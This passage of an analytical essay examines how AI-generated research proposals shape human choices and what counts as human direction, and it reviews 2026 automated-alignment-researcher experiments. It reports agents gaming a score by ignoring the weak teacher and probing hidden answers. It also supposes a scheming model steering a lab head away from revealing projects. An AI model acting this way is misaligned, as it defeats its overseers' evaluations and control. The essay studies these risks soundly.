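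Examples can similarly restrict what people design. In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith showed some engineers a sample design before asking for their own, and found that they tended to copy its features, including flawed ones. In 2024 Samangi Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues asked sixty people to sketch ideas for a design after seeing an example. Those who used an AI image generator kept closer to the example than those who worked without help, and produced fewer ideas, with less variety and originality.

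The order of a list also influences readers, even experts. The National Bureau of Economic Research used to email economists a weekly list of new papers in effectively random order. In 2017, Daniel Feenberg and colleagues reported that the paper at the top was about 30% more likely to attract views, downloads and later citations. A system that ranks its own ideas gives its first choice the same advantage. This is useful if the ranking is good, but the models in Kanke's experiment ranked their own experiments poorly.

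None of these experiments involved people choosing among a model's research ideas, so the size of the effect in that setting is uncertain. The design fixation experiments are probably the closest match, since a researcher who reads ten proposals before thinking about the problem has likewise seen examples first. The wheel experiment is a weaker match, because an estimate of an unknown number is easier to shift than a judgement on a subject someone knows well.

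The amount a model writes may also influence the reader. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and champion debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive, apparently because they supplied more information more quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI system limited to human speed and length.

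This puts a researcher's own ideas at a disadvantage. A model can attach a page of reasons and references to every proposal, while an idea she has while reading starts as a sentence in the margin. She may prefer the model's idea because it is further developed, even if hers would be better after the same amount of work.

Knowing that a model wrote the case may not protect her. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Their support for the policies shifted by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the shift was about the same whether a label credited the argument to an AI system, a human expert or nobody.

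The best evidence against a large effect is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

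This result suggests that a slight slant that shows up now and then in ordinary use will not change a person's views much. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the large effects found in studies have not appeared outside them. People seldom ask a chatbot to change their politics, and they can end the conversation when they like.

A researcher who asks for proposals has chosen to read a model's case on the subject she is about to decide, so her situation is closer to the open conversation than to the covert one. She may also be easier to persuade, since people usually have some opinion about economic policy but may have none about a method they have just heard of. But she can test a research idea, and she has professional reasons to look for its faults.

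The experiment also tested only arguments. The covert chatbot argued against a view its users knew they already held. When a list omits an option, the reader has nothing to resist, and a survey of her opinions would not reveal the omission, because she has no opinion about an idea she has never encountered.

### Why a shared adviser is different

People have always relied on others for ideas, and those others also leave some out. Kyle Stanford argues in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015) that modern scientific institutions leave out more than earlier ones did. An eighteenth-century gentleman scientist could study what he liked, but today's scientists usually have to persuade a panel of established colleagues before they can start, and younger ones work on their supervisors' projects. Researchers under 40 received more than half of the NIH's competitive awards in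 1980 but fewer than 17% in 2003. In one experiment Stanford cites, reviewers rated made-up studies of conventional treatments above made-up studies of unorthodox ones, although the evidence was equally strong.

So it would be unfair to compare a model's list with an open search that hardly any scientist carries out. A model may well widen a single laboratory's options, as Co-Scientist did for Pertl's group, and a supervisor with a favourite theory can be a narrower source of ideas than any system in Tang and Yang's study. The human papers in that study came from a great many authors, so its results don't show that a model's range is narrower than one person's.

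The comparison changes when many laboratories take their ideas from the same source, because restrictions that come from a common source reduce the variety of approaches across a field. Stanford points out that wealthy patrons sometimes restricted the research they paid for, but each had different whims, so their restrictions did little to reduce that variety.

Suppose any one adviser has a 90% chance of overlooking a certain promising idea. If 50 laboratories each consult a different adviser, and the advisers' oversights are independent, the chance that all of them miss the idea is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If all 50 rely on one list from a model that is as likely as any adviser to overlook the idea, the chance is 90%. Each laboratory has a 10% chance of seeing the idea in either case, but with a shared list the whole field will probably miss it.

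Real cases fall between these extremes. Human advisers share training and fashions, and a model's answers vary with the prompt and from run to run. Using several models helps somewhat. In Tang and Yang's study, the average distance between ideas was about 0.55 for ideas from the same model, 0.570 for ideas from different models, and 0.599 for human papers, so mixing models closed less than half of the gap between a single model and the human papers.

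The effect on a field depends on whether researchers add a model's ideas to their own or use them instead. If all 50 laboratories kept asking their own advisers and also read the model's list, the field could only gain options. If the list replaces those conversations, or if people read it first and find it hard to think of anything else, the field loses the differences between laboratories that would have led one of them to the missing idea. Godfrey-Smith and Forber's answer to Stanford relies on those differences, because a large community catches more than an individual only if its members don't all overlook the same things.

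A shared list could cause trouble even if its ideas are good. Stanford cites Kevin Zollman's work on simplified models of scientific communities. In these models, researchers who communicated more freely agreed sooner but were also more likely to settle on a mistaken or inferior theory, because they dropped the alternatives too quickly. Laboratories that read the same ranked list might also drop alternatives too quickly, even without communicating, because they would all start with the idea at the top.

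## What counts as human direction

People disagree about whether picking from a model's list amounts to directing the research. Suppose the head of a laboratory asks a model what her group should study next about how AI systems deceive people. The model returns ten ranked proposals, each with a research question and a plan. The top one would test whether models mislead users more often when they believe nobody is monitoring them. She reads it, decides it is sensible and approves it. Whether she has directed the project depends on what "direction" means, and there are at least four possible definitions.

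| Criterion | People direct a project if ... | The lab head's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | a person thought of the research question | Fails, though she chose the area |
| Veto | a person could have refused the project, and it would then not have gone ahead | Passes |
| Responsiveness | different human aims would have led to a suitably different project | Unknown until somebody varies the aims |
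| Accountability | a named person answers for the choice, can give reasons for it and has real authority to reject it | Depends on what she can explain and whether she could really have said no |

Judging human direction by who thought of the question is both too strict and too lenient, though it fits the everyday idea that a project is yours if you thought of it. It would exclude the many doctoral students who get their questions from supervisors, as well as Pertl, who did not invent the problem of attacking MYC. It would also include someone who thought of a question but lost control of it when a model decided what would count as deception.

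Almost anyone in charge of a laboratory passes the veto test, even a head who approves every proposal without reading it. The right to refuse also gives little control to someone whose alternative to accepting is bad, as in the setter model.

The arrangement is responsive if different aims would have led to a different project, and if each project serves the aims that led to it better than the others would. The lab head could test this by telling the model that she cares about explaining deception rather than detecting it, then checking whether a suitable new proposal ranks first. The result might be mixed, since a model could respond to her aims when choosing topics but not when choosing methods.

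This criterion does not require anyone to choose. A project would meet it even if a model inferred her aims from her old emails and started the work without asking her. The criterion also assumes she has aims of her own. If she formed them while reading the model's list, the project may respond to aims the model gave her.

### The right to decide and control of the decision

The veto test is weak partly because a person can have the right to decide without controlling the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But if she cannot tell good projects from bad ones, overruling him may leave her with something worse, so her best policy is to approve what he recommends, which gives him real authority.

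In their model, the superior learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only he is informed, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests agree. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. Before subtracting the cost of finding out, she can expect

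EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose the lab head has time to judge the options properly in 20% of cases, and the model can do so in 90% of the rest. She picks the project 20% of the time, the model picks it 72% of the time, and 8% of the time there is no project. She signs every approval, but the model picks 78% of the projects that go ahead.

A better model gives the lab head less reason to study its proposals closely. Judging the options herself gains her (1 − αe)B. If α is 0.9, she gains 0.55B when the model is informed half the time, but only 0.1B when it always is. Relying on the model is then reasonable, if α really is 0.9. Aghion and Tirole assume that she knows α. A real lab head has to estimate it, largely by studying the proposals, and a better model gives her little reason to do that.

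Superiors also approve more on trust when they have many subordinates or little time, and someone supervising dozens of agents probably has both problems. Aghion and Tirole mention outside thesis examiners, who usually have to accept a thesis if they get involved only after it is finished.

An uninformed superior still has some power if certain projects would be worse than doing nothing. She can withhold approval until her subordinate rules those projects out with evidence she can check. A lab head who cannot judge a whole plan might use her veto this way to get answers about its particular dangers.

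The number of times superiors overrule subordinates is an imperfect measure of real authority. Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect to fail, so a low count is ambiguous, as the New Haven commission's silence was.

Their theory also gives human superiors a reason to overrule subordinates less often, because subordinates who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects. A language model presumably does not reduce its effort for this reason, so the lab head can probably overrule it more freely than she could a student.

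### Supervisors and funders

Doctoral supervision is one of Aghion and Tirole's examples. At first the supervisor usually knows more than the student and has both formal and real authority. By the end the student may know more about the thesis than anyone else, and the supervisor's approval is largely formal. Few people object, since the training is meant to produce someone who can take over. The computer scientist Emmanuel Jeannot writes in *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) that supervisors also pass on "a sense of what questions are worth asking". The student defends the thesis and answers for it afterwards. When a model gains real authority over a laboratory's projects, no new researcher learns to answer for them.

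Research funders are a closer match for the lab head, because they regularly choose among ideas that other people proposed. The NIH awards many of its grants for projects that scientists propose themselves and other scientists evaluate. It also runs competitions that each set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children.

In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Kyle Myers (2019) studied whether the targeted money changes what scientists do. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and the winners' papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

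Myers also used scientists' decisions about which competitions to enter to estimate how much money it would take to change their direction. To change their research by 30%, a common amount in the data, they would have to expect about $4 million, far more than any common NIH grant provides. Money had much less influence on whether they applied than how closely the topic resembled their earlier work, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). The competitions may still be worth the extra cost, because Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants.

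The NIH can veto any proposal, but getting scientists to work on something else is expensive, so it has only modest power to redirect them. Myers attributes this expense to the specialised training of modern biomedical scientists. Somebody can move a model to a new area by rewriting one sentence of its instructions, so in this respect a model may be easier for a lab head to direct than scientists are for the NIH.

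### A named person who answers for the choice

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, give the fullest account of accountability. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, so that their argument will not expire as models improve. They hold that one indispensable aim of science is durable, collective human understanding, in the service of human ends and values. From this they derive a two-part test for when researchers may delegate a task to AI:

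- **Human understanding.** The scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so in future.
- **Human direction.** Accountable people must keep the judgements about which questions matter and what findings mean for human ends.

Heidari and Mohseni divide the second responsibility between two groups. Stakeholders, meaning human institutions and the communities that research affects, have authority over its goals, priorities and uses. Researchers have authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretation, and answer to the scientific community. These areas overlap. For example, how much evidence is enough when a mistake would have serious consequences depends partly on values, and the two groups may have to decide it together.

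Under this test, a model may suggest research questions, but researchers should choose which to pursue. Heidari and Mohseni do not try to enforce this with a rule about who chose, because nobody can see whether a person "chose" a hypothesis that an AI had ranked first. Nobody can see whether a researcher formed a view before asking the model, either. A rule requiring people to forgo a better tool in private may be no more than an aspiration, because nobody can check whether they comply.

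Heidari and Mohseni treat human direction as accountability. In their view, a named person answers for each research question, endorses it for reasons they can state, and has real authority to reject the AI's proposals. Grant panels and reviewers can question that person. Heidari and Mohseni reserve rules about how the work is done for courses, examinations and supervised training, where somebody can watch it.

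It is clear who is accountable for the framework in their own paper, but it would be hard to say exactly who originated it. Heidari discloses that Claude recommended building the framework on a single principle, identified four of the main objections and suggested the wording of the two-part test, which she adopted with minor changes. She wrote the thesis, the outline and the first draft without AI, and she describes the decision to use a single principle as her own.

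By this standard, the lab head directs the project if she was free to turn it down and can explain why it deserves a year of her group's time. She could give that explanation by repeating the reasons in the model's proposal, so it would be more revealing to ask why she preferred it to the second proposal on the list, or what would have made her refuse it.

The authority to reject proposals also depends on the test's requirement of understanding. If nobody in her laboratory understands the proposals well enough to find fault with them, she has only what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, in that no rule prevents her from rejecting them.

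Accountability for one approval does not cover the whole project. Tan (2025), in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, describes selection as continually deciding which directions to pursue and which to abandon. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. A lab head who had approved those aims could be accountable for a different project by the end of that day.

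### If a model knew what people wanted

An AI that understood human values perfectly could choose research questions that suited people better than the ones they choose now. Scientists and funders already make most of these decisions with little input from the people affected. The AI would be as responsive as anyone could wish, so it is unclear what people would lose by letting it decide.

Heidari and Mohseni grant the premise and welcome AI systems that gather people's preferences and propose research agendas. But they reply that a community partly decides what it cares about by deliberating, so its values are not fixed facts to be discovered. They compare choosing research questions to an election. Even if an AI could predict the result with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

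The claim that deliberation settles which questions matter relies on the work of the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In *Organizing Inquiry*, a chapter of a 2001 book, Kitcher argues that science seeks significant truths rather than truths of any kind, and that significance depends on context. There is therefore no neutral scale for ranking research questions. He also rejects choosing projects by simple majority vote, which he thinks would produce a "tyranny of the ignorant".

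Kitcher instead imagines an ideal deliberation among people who represent the range of views in a society. After learning what each line of research might offer, they revise their preferences, explain them to one another, and revise them again in light of others' needs. They then agree or vote on a weighted list of outcomes they want. Disinterested experts estimate how likely each project is to deliver those outcomes. An arbitrator works out the best agenda for each possible budget, within moral limits on research, and the deliberators choose among these agendas.

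However, Kitcher does not require anyone to hold this deliberation, and suspects that holding it across a whole population would be an "extraordinarily bad idea". Science is well ordered, in his sense, if its institutions reach the decisions the ideal deliberators would have made. This standard fits badly with the election analogy, because an AI that correctly predicted the deliberators' decisions could meet it when setting the agenda without consulting anybody.

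Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, provides better support for Heidari and Mohseni. He argues that a merely hypothetical procedure does not seem to provide the liberty and self-government that people value in democracy. Larroulet Philippi (2018), in *Well-Ordered Science*, objects instead that the ideal gives no benchmark because nobody can know what the ideal deliberators would decide. Perfect prediction of their decisions would resolve this objection but not Keren's.

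Keren does not conclude that the public should vote on research, though. People have some right to spend their own money and time on the questions they like. The answer to a question with no foreseeable practical use usually matters most to the scientists working on it, which may entitle them to more say. The physicist David Goodstein, reviewing Kitcher's book for *American Scientist*, prefers the existing system because it tends to find scientists with an instinct for important questions and give them resources.

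The election analogy is therefore strongest for large public decisions, such as how much to spend on cancer or AI safety. It is weaker for the lab head, since nobody votes on her projects whether or not a model proposes them. Heidari and Mohseni accept that full deliberation is not practical for every decision. They would reserve it for matters such as research priorities and the meaning of major findings, and let people delegate many routine choices.

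They also concede that human judgement can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests. If AI working alone could cure a disease years sooner, people could die because of an insistence on human-led research. They reply that doctors can use a treatment that works before anyone understands it, as they did with general anaesthesia for more than a century. But they acknowledge that this only partly answers the objection, because resources used to understand existing results are not available for finding new ones.

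One proposal would let stakeholders suspend the understanding requirement for the research itself in exceptional emergencies. Stakeholders or their legitimate representatives would have to make this decision democratically and disclose it, and researchers would later give priority to understanding the results. The direction requirement would still apply, so people would decide which disease to cure, but they would have little real authority over research they had agreed not to understand.

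### Whose direction it is

All four criteria leave open which people's aims count. The lab head might think of a question herself, defend it well and get the project she wanted, while the public that pays for it would have preferred a different one.

Jeannot raises this problem on a national scale. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is a programme to connect AI systems with supercomputers across 17 national laboratories and double scientific productivity within ten years. Its priorities include energy, materials, biology and defence-related physics. Climate science is missing, which Jeannot attributes to an administration that has downgraded climate research. In his view, the programme's agenda belongs to the institutions that built it rather than to science.

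By the four criteria, this is human direction. People chose the priorities and, if Jeannot's explanation is correct, the omission shows that the programme responded closely to what they wanted. An elected government also has a better claim to set public research priorities than a model, and arguably a better one than a laboratory or a company.

Jeannot's stronger argument is that voters can replace the government, but the infrastructure remains and limits what its successors can do. Research outside the programme's agenda may become slower, less visible and harder to fund, even if nobody forbids it. Private partners also have an interest in questions that suit their computers and might make money. This is a forecast, and Jeannot does not measure the effect. If it is right, a programme could respond well to its founders but poorly to everyone after them.

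He contrasts this with the usual way of setting science's agenda, in which thousands of researchers follow their own curiosity. Nobody planned the discovery of penicillin or of the link between *H. pylori* and stomach ulcers. Myers's results suggest that this variety survives pressure from funders partly because scientists are expensive to redirect. If models do most of the work and change direction on request, whoever writes their instructions could redirect a large part of a field at little cost. The responsiveness that helps a lab head control her project could therefore give a ministry or an AI company much more control over science than funders have had.

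### Safety and legitimacy

For safety, responsiveness is the most important of the four criteria, because the main danger is that research continues in a harmful direction when people would want it to change. A name on the approval form does not prevent that. But the project has to respond to the requests that matter. A scheming model might follow every ordinary change of topic and still steer the lab head away from a project that would expose its aims, so she would learn little about that case from its compliance on harmless topics.

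She therefore also needs a veto, and enough independent knowledge to use it well. Heidari and Mohseni similarly describe human direction as a check that does not depend on the systems whose proposals people are judging. They add that this reason for human checks would be weaker if people could verify that AI systems were reliable and shared their aims.

Legitimacy depends mainly on whether the person is accountable to those the research affects. Heidari and Mohseni's argument from self-government would apply just as strongly to a perfectly aligned AI, because a system that always chose what people would have wanted would still have taken the decision from them. A project can also be legitimate without being safe. For example, the lab head might give the right people honest reasons for a project that a scheming model had slanted.

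Where a question comes from contributes little directly to either, but it may matter over time, because people who never think of questions themselves could lose the judgement they need to reject a bad one.

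## Experiments that vary how much people decide

Four experiments published in 2026 divided the decisions in a research project differently between people and AI systems. In October, Fujimura's *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* described agents that chose their own questions within an area set out in a sentence or two. In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described agents that worked on a fixed problem with a fixed metric. Anthropic calls these agents automated alignment researchers, or AARs, because they propose, run and revise alignment experiments by themselves.

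*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) compared AARs that started from a human researcher's idea with AARs that found their own. *Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?* (Liu, Choi and colleagues, January 2026) varied how much control researchers had over a system that drafts research proposals.

| Study | What people fixed | What the AI decided | What varied |
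|---|---|---|---|
| Fujimura | The area, and a procedure for choosing questions | The research question, data, method and write-up | The wording of the area, during development |
| Wen and colleagues | The problem, metric, models and datasets | Which methods to try | Whether each agent had its own starting direction |
| Chen and colleagues | The alignment failures, the benchmarks and the side effects to avoid | Which training methods and data to try | Whether a run started from a researcher's idea |
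| Liu and colleagues | The topic and the choice of a first idea | Which first ideas to offer, and much of the draft | How far the user controlled the draft |

### A sentence that changes the topic

Fujimura's instructions to the research agent are about 7,300 words long but don't specify a topic. Under a separate procedure, the agent writes at least a dozen candidate questions, checks them for common faults and scores them. It picks the one with the highest total for impact, novelty and three similar qualities, carries out the study on a laptop with public data, and writes a paper. No person chooses among the candidates, but people still decided more than the research area, because the procedure defines what makes a question good.

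Before settling on a final version, Fujimura ran the system 13 times and revised the instructions between runs. The topics changed a great deal.

| What the instructions said about the area | Model | Candidate questions | Study the agent chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, with "AI-era problems" welcome | Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 of 16 about AI or tools for it | Silent errors in the editing tools of coding agents |
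| Computer science, for future AI research agents to read | Claude Opus 5.5 | 16 of 19 about AI behaviour or research practice | Whether AI agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
| Computer science, for researchers and practitioners to read | GPT-6.1 Sol | 11 of 15 about computer systems | A way of ranking documents in search |
| No set field, with a hint about societal problems | GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 of 15 about societal problems | Monitoring of PFAS, a group of pollutants, in drinking water |

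These were not controlled comparisons. Fujimura changed other parts of the instructions at the same time, sometimes changed the model too, and classified the candidates without an independent check. The move to societal problems is the clearest case, since the two runs before it used the same model and environment. The description of the area hardly changed between those two runs, and the later one repeated seven of the earlier one's candidates without having seen them. The societal run repeated none of the candidates from either run. But its instructions also named different readers and told the agent not to take topics from its own working limits, so the one-sentence hint may not explain the whole difference. Fujimura also never removed the field without adding a hint, so the run shows the effect of changing the area rather than the effect of giving the agent more freedom.

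These agents were responsive on topic, since a small change in what people asked for came with a large change in the questions. But some of the changes look accidental. In one run, 7 of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data, apparently because the instructions limited the agent's computing resources. People who mention a storage limit don't usually intend it as a research topic. People can therefore strongly influence an agent's questions without having much control over them.

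A managing agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 also helped revise the instructions. After each development run, it wrote an assessment that led to the next version, which Fujimura approved. Even the choice of area therefore involved some advice from a model.

Fujimura then stopped changing the system and reported five consecutive runs, all on new technology applied to societal problems. One was a pilot that Fujimura decided to count after seeing three of the later results, and disclosed as a departure from the plan. The agents wrote 77 candidate questions across nine fields, from health to cultural heritage, but they kept returning to the same data sources. All five runs listed AlphaEarth, a public collection of numerical summaries of satellite images, and four of the five chosen studies used it. The last two studies both used the same inventory of American wetlands.

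The selection procedure explains part of this repetition. It required public data to check the answers against and a recent technology with public outputs, and few resources meet both conditions. One agent dropped its second-best question, about whether software that separates sounds preserves faint bird calls, because it could not access the software. Fujimura used the same research model in all five runs, so it is unclear from these runs how much of the repetition came from the model's tendencies.

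A second model, GPT-6 Astra, acted as a critic in each run. Across the runs, it made 119 comments on the agents' top five candidates, and the agents fully or partly accepted 89 of them. The critic never changed which question an agent chose, but the rules made such a change unlikely. It saw only the top five candidates, and the agent could not use the critic's rankings or new topics as grounds for accepting or rejecting a candidate.

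The critic did change how the agents studied their questions. One agent had planned to measure the diversity of Swiss crops from a computer-classified map and check its results against the same map. After the critic's comments, it used farmers' declarations instead. This kind of advice improves a study without changing its purpose.

### Fixing the problem and the metric

Wen and colleagues left much less for the AI to decide. They chose weak-to-strong supervision, a stand-in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The question is how to train the stronger model to outperform the weak one.

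The metric is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. If the weak model scores w, the strong model scores s when it learns from correct labels, and a new method brings the strong model to a score of a, then

PGR = (a − w) / (s − w).

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model could get 80%. A method that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AARs, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, worked for five more days (800 hours combined) and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

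The comparison favours the agents in some ways. The researchers tuned known methods instead of inventing new ones, and the agents started with those methods already built and worked for many more hours. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them keep whatever happened to score well. Still, a gap this large probably reflects real progress on the task. When Wen and colleagues applied the agents' best method to new datasets, it reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the best human result was about half as high. The agents' second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on coding worse.

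Wen and colleagues tried one of the methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The method had recovered 78% of the gap between the small models, but it improved Sonnet 4 by only half a point, which was within the noise. They tried only this one method, and they suspect that they elicited the larger model's judgements too crudely. But *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, also warns that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

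The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On the coding task, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks, and when they patched the system, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries.

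People had set the problem and the metric, but they still had to decide which high scores counted as answers to their question. Ignoring the teacher raises the PGR without showing how to learn from a weak supervisor.

### Who wrote the starting directions

Each of the nine successful AARs began with a different short, vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Wen and colleagues also ran nine AARs without separate directions. These AARs quickly converged on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic, they reached almost triple the researchers' PGR, which means somewhat less than 0.69.

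The directions seem to have come from people. Anthropic writes that "we prompted each one" with a different starting place, and Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) says in his newsletter, *Import AI 454*, that a human assigned them. Neither account rules out that a model helped with the wording.

Clark suggests that people would lose their only meaningful role in this research if machines could propose effective directions themselves. This understates the importance of the other choices people made, including the problem, the metric and the data. It also assumes that the directions helped because people chose them well, which the study doesn't show. The agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. The directions may have helped mainly by making the agents try different approaches, and drawing methods at random from a list might have worked as well.

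In early trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of research ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse with these than with directions written by people. Claude's ideas clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded sensible failed in practice after the agents had spent time on them. These trials don't establish that people give better directions than models do, because Claude's ideas were specific and the human directions were vague. A fair test would also have given agents vague directions written by Claude.

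### Thirty runs with a researcher's idea and thirty without

Chen and colleagues tested human direction more thoroughly. Their AARs, based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten kinds of failure out of small language models. These included deception, sycophancy (flattering the user's opinions), and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Usually, five AARs worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each training attempt had about half an hour on one graphics processor.

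For each failure, people selected three to five benchmarks. The score on each benchmark measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the new method closed. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which drops more than an ordinary average when a method does poorly on one benchmark. For example, a method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps has an ordinary average of about 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

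According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, with the lowest figure for sycophancy and the highest for reward hacking. All ten also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. The researchers had an average of two and a half years' experience in technical AI safety and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best AAR method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the winning AAR method was the best of about 150.

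The experiment on direction reused the same 30 ideas. In each of 30 new runs, the AARs received one researcher's idea and were told to implement it faithfully, then improve it, and to abandon it only if another approach clearly did better after a fair trial. In another 30 runs on the same failures, the AARs chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores.

This comparison tests only whether the AARs benefit from one more idea, supplied by a researcher who had read much of the same literature. As Chen and colleagues point out, it does not test whether human ideas help, because the AARs in both groups began by surveying published work. Even the runs without a researcher's idea relied heavily on human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods the AARs proposed followed one published technique.

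The researchers' ideas were also often close to what the AARs would have tried. For deception, the best human idea and the best AAR method both relied on training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. The result might have been different with more senior researchers, who might have had more unusual ideas, or with people who could keep advising the agents as results came in.

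### Why directions helped in one study but not the other

Human starting directions raised the score in Anthropic's April result but made no difference in its August result. The way the directions were assigned may explain this. In April, each agent in the team had a different direction, which made the team more varied. In the main August comparison, all the agents in a run shared one idea, which would not make a team more varied and might make it less so.

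Chen and colleagues ran a jailbreak experiment that more closely matched the April study. They compared teams with no human idea, teams whose five agents shared one human idea, and teams whose five agents each had a different one, with seven runs of each kind. To measure variety, they sorted the proposed methods into eight families and calculated the Shannon entropy. This is 0 bits if all recent proposals belong to one family and 3 bits if they are evenly spread across all eight.

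Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits, which is about as varied as an even mix of 3.7 families. Teams that shared one idea began at 1.5 bits, or about 2.8 families. The difference disappeared within about 20 proposals, and in the second half of the runs all three kinds of team were close to 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families. The teams without human ideas finished with the highest average score, but the difference was within the margin of error.

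Several differences between the studies might explain why variety lasted in April and not in August. The April directions were vague, so an agent could keep following one while changing its method completely. The August ideas were detailed procedures, so an agent could finish testing one and then drop it. The August agents also started with a shared survey of known methods, but Wen and colleagues describe no such step. Finally, the August agents used a newer model, which may need less help.

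The task may matter too. If one known technique works well on jailbreaks, agents lose little by all adopting it, whereas a wider search may help more with weak-to-strong supervision. Across the ten failures, Chen and colleagues found no link between the variety of the agents' methods and how well the agents did. But the agents made about 80% of their progress in the first quarter of a run, and for most of the failures they settled on a single kind of method only later.

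The April result is also less certain because it compares one team of nine agents with separate directions to one team without, so some of the difference could be chance. The August result comes from 60 runs for the main comparison and 21 for the test with jailbreaks. The most plausible reading of both results is that giving parallel agents different starting points can help when they would otherwise pursue similar ideas, but that the expertise behind those starting points has not yet made a measurable difference.

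Crowding can happen without agents copying one another. Fujimura's runs had no access to each other's work and still arrived at the same satellite data. Anthropic's agents could read one another's results, which probably sped up the crowding but also seems to have helped their scores. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents working on sycophancy from sharing results, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%, though there was only one run of each kind.

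A rule applied throughout a run had a larger effect on novelty than a starting idea had on variety. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues let the AARs train only methods that another model rated as surprising enough. For sycophancy, the winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 out of 100, compared with 36 for the human idea. Its benchmark score also improved, but it did worse in simulated conversations designed to provoke sycophancy. For power seeking, the novelty rating rose from 42 to 66, and the new method did much better in the simulated conversations. People can evidently push these agents away from obvious methods without supplying any ideas, but it's hard to predict whether the results will be better.

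### What researchers made of more control

In these three studies, nobody steered the agents while they worked. Liu and colleagues studied people who could. They randomly assigned 54 researchers, mostly doctoral students, to one of three versions of a system that turns keywords into a research proposal. In every version, the researcher supplied keywords, and the system offered several first ideas that the researcher could choose from and edit. The versions differed in what happened next:

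- **Low control:** agents found the literature, wrote the proposal, criticised it and revised it, and the researcher could accept the result or try again.
- **Medium control:** the researcher could also select papers, request changes to whole sections and choose among suggested improvements.
- **Intensive control:** the researcher could also edit the text directly, comment on the criticisms and rewrite the suggested improvements.

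The study therefore varied how much control the researcher had over an idea's development, but the researcher always chose the topic. Each person spent 35 to 40 minutes on the task and then completed a questionnaire and an interview.

More control did not reliably make people feel better supported. On a creativity support index with a maximum of 100, the average score was 59.7 with low control, 53.1 with medium and 63.2 with intensive. Reported effort hardly varied, at 50.4, 52.6 and 51.6. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Liu and colleagues had calculated that they would need 160 participants to detect a medium-sized effect. The study could easily have missed a real benefit or harm from control, and the lower support score at medium control may be chance.

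The interviews suggest that effort stayed level because the system saved people the work of writing but left them to check its citations, methods and feasibility without having followed the reasoning behind them. One participant described adopting "a reviewer mindset". Another, who had the most control, could not tell whether the social network analysis that the system proposed would suit the research question, so being able to edit the proposal was little help.

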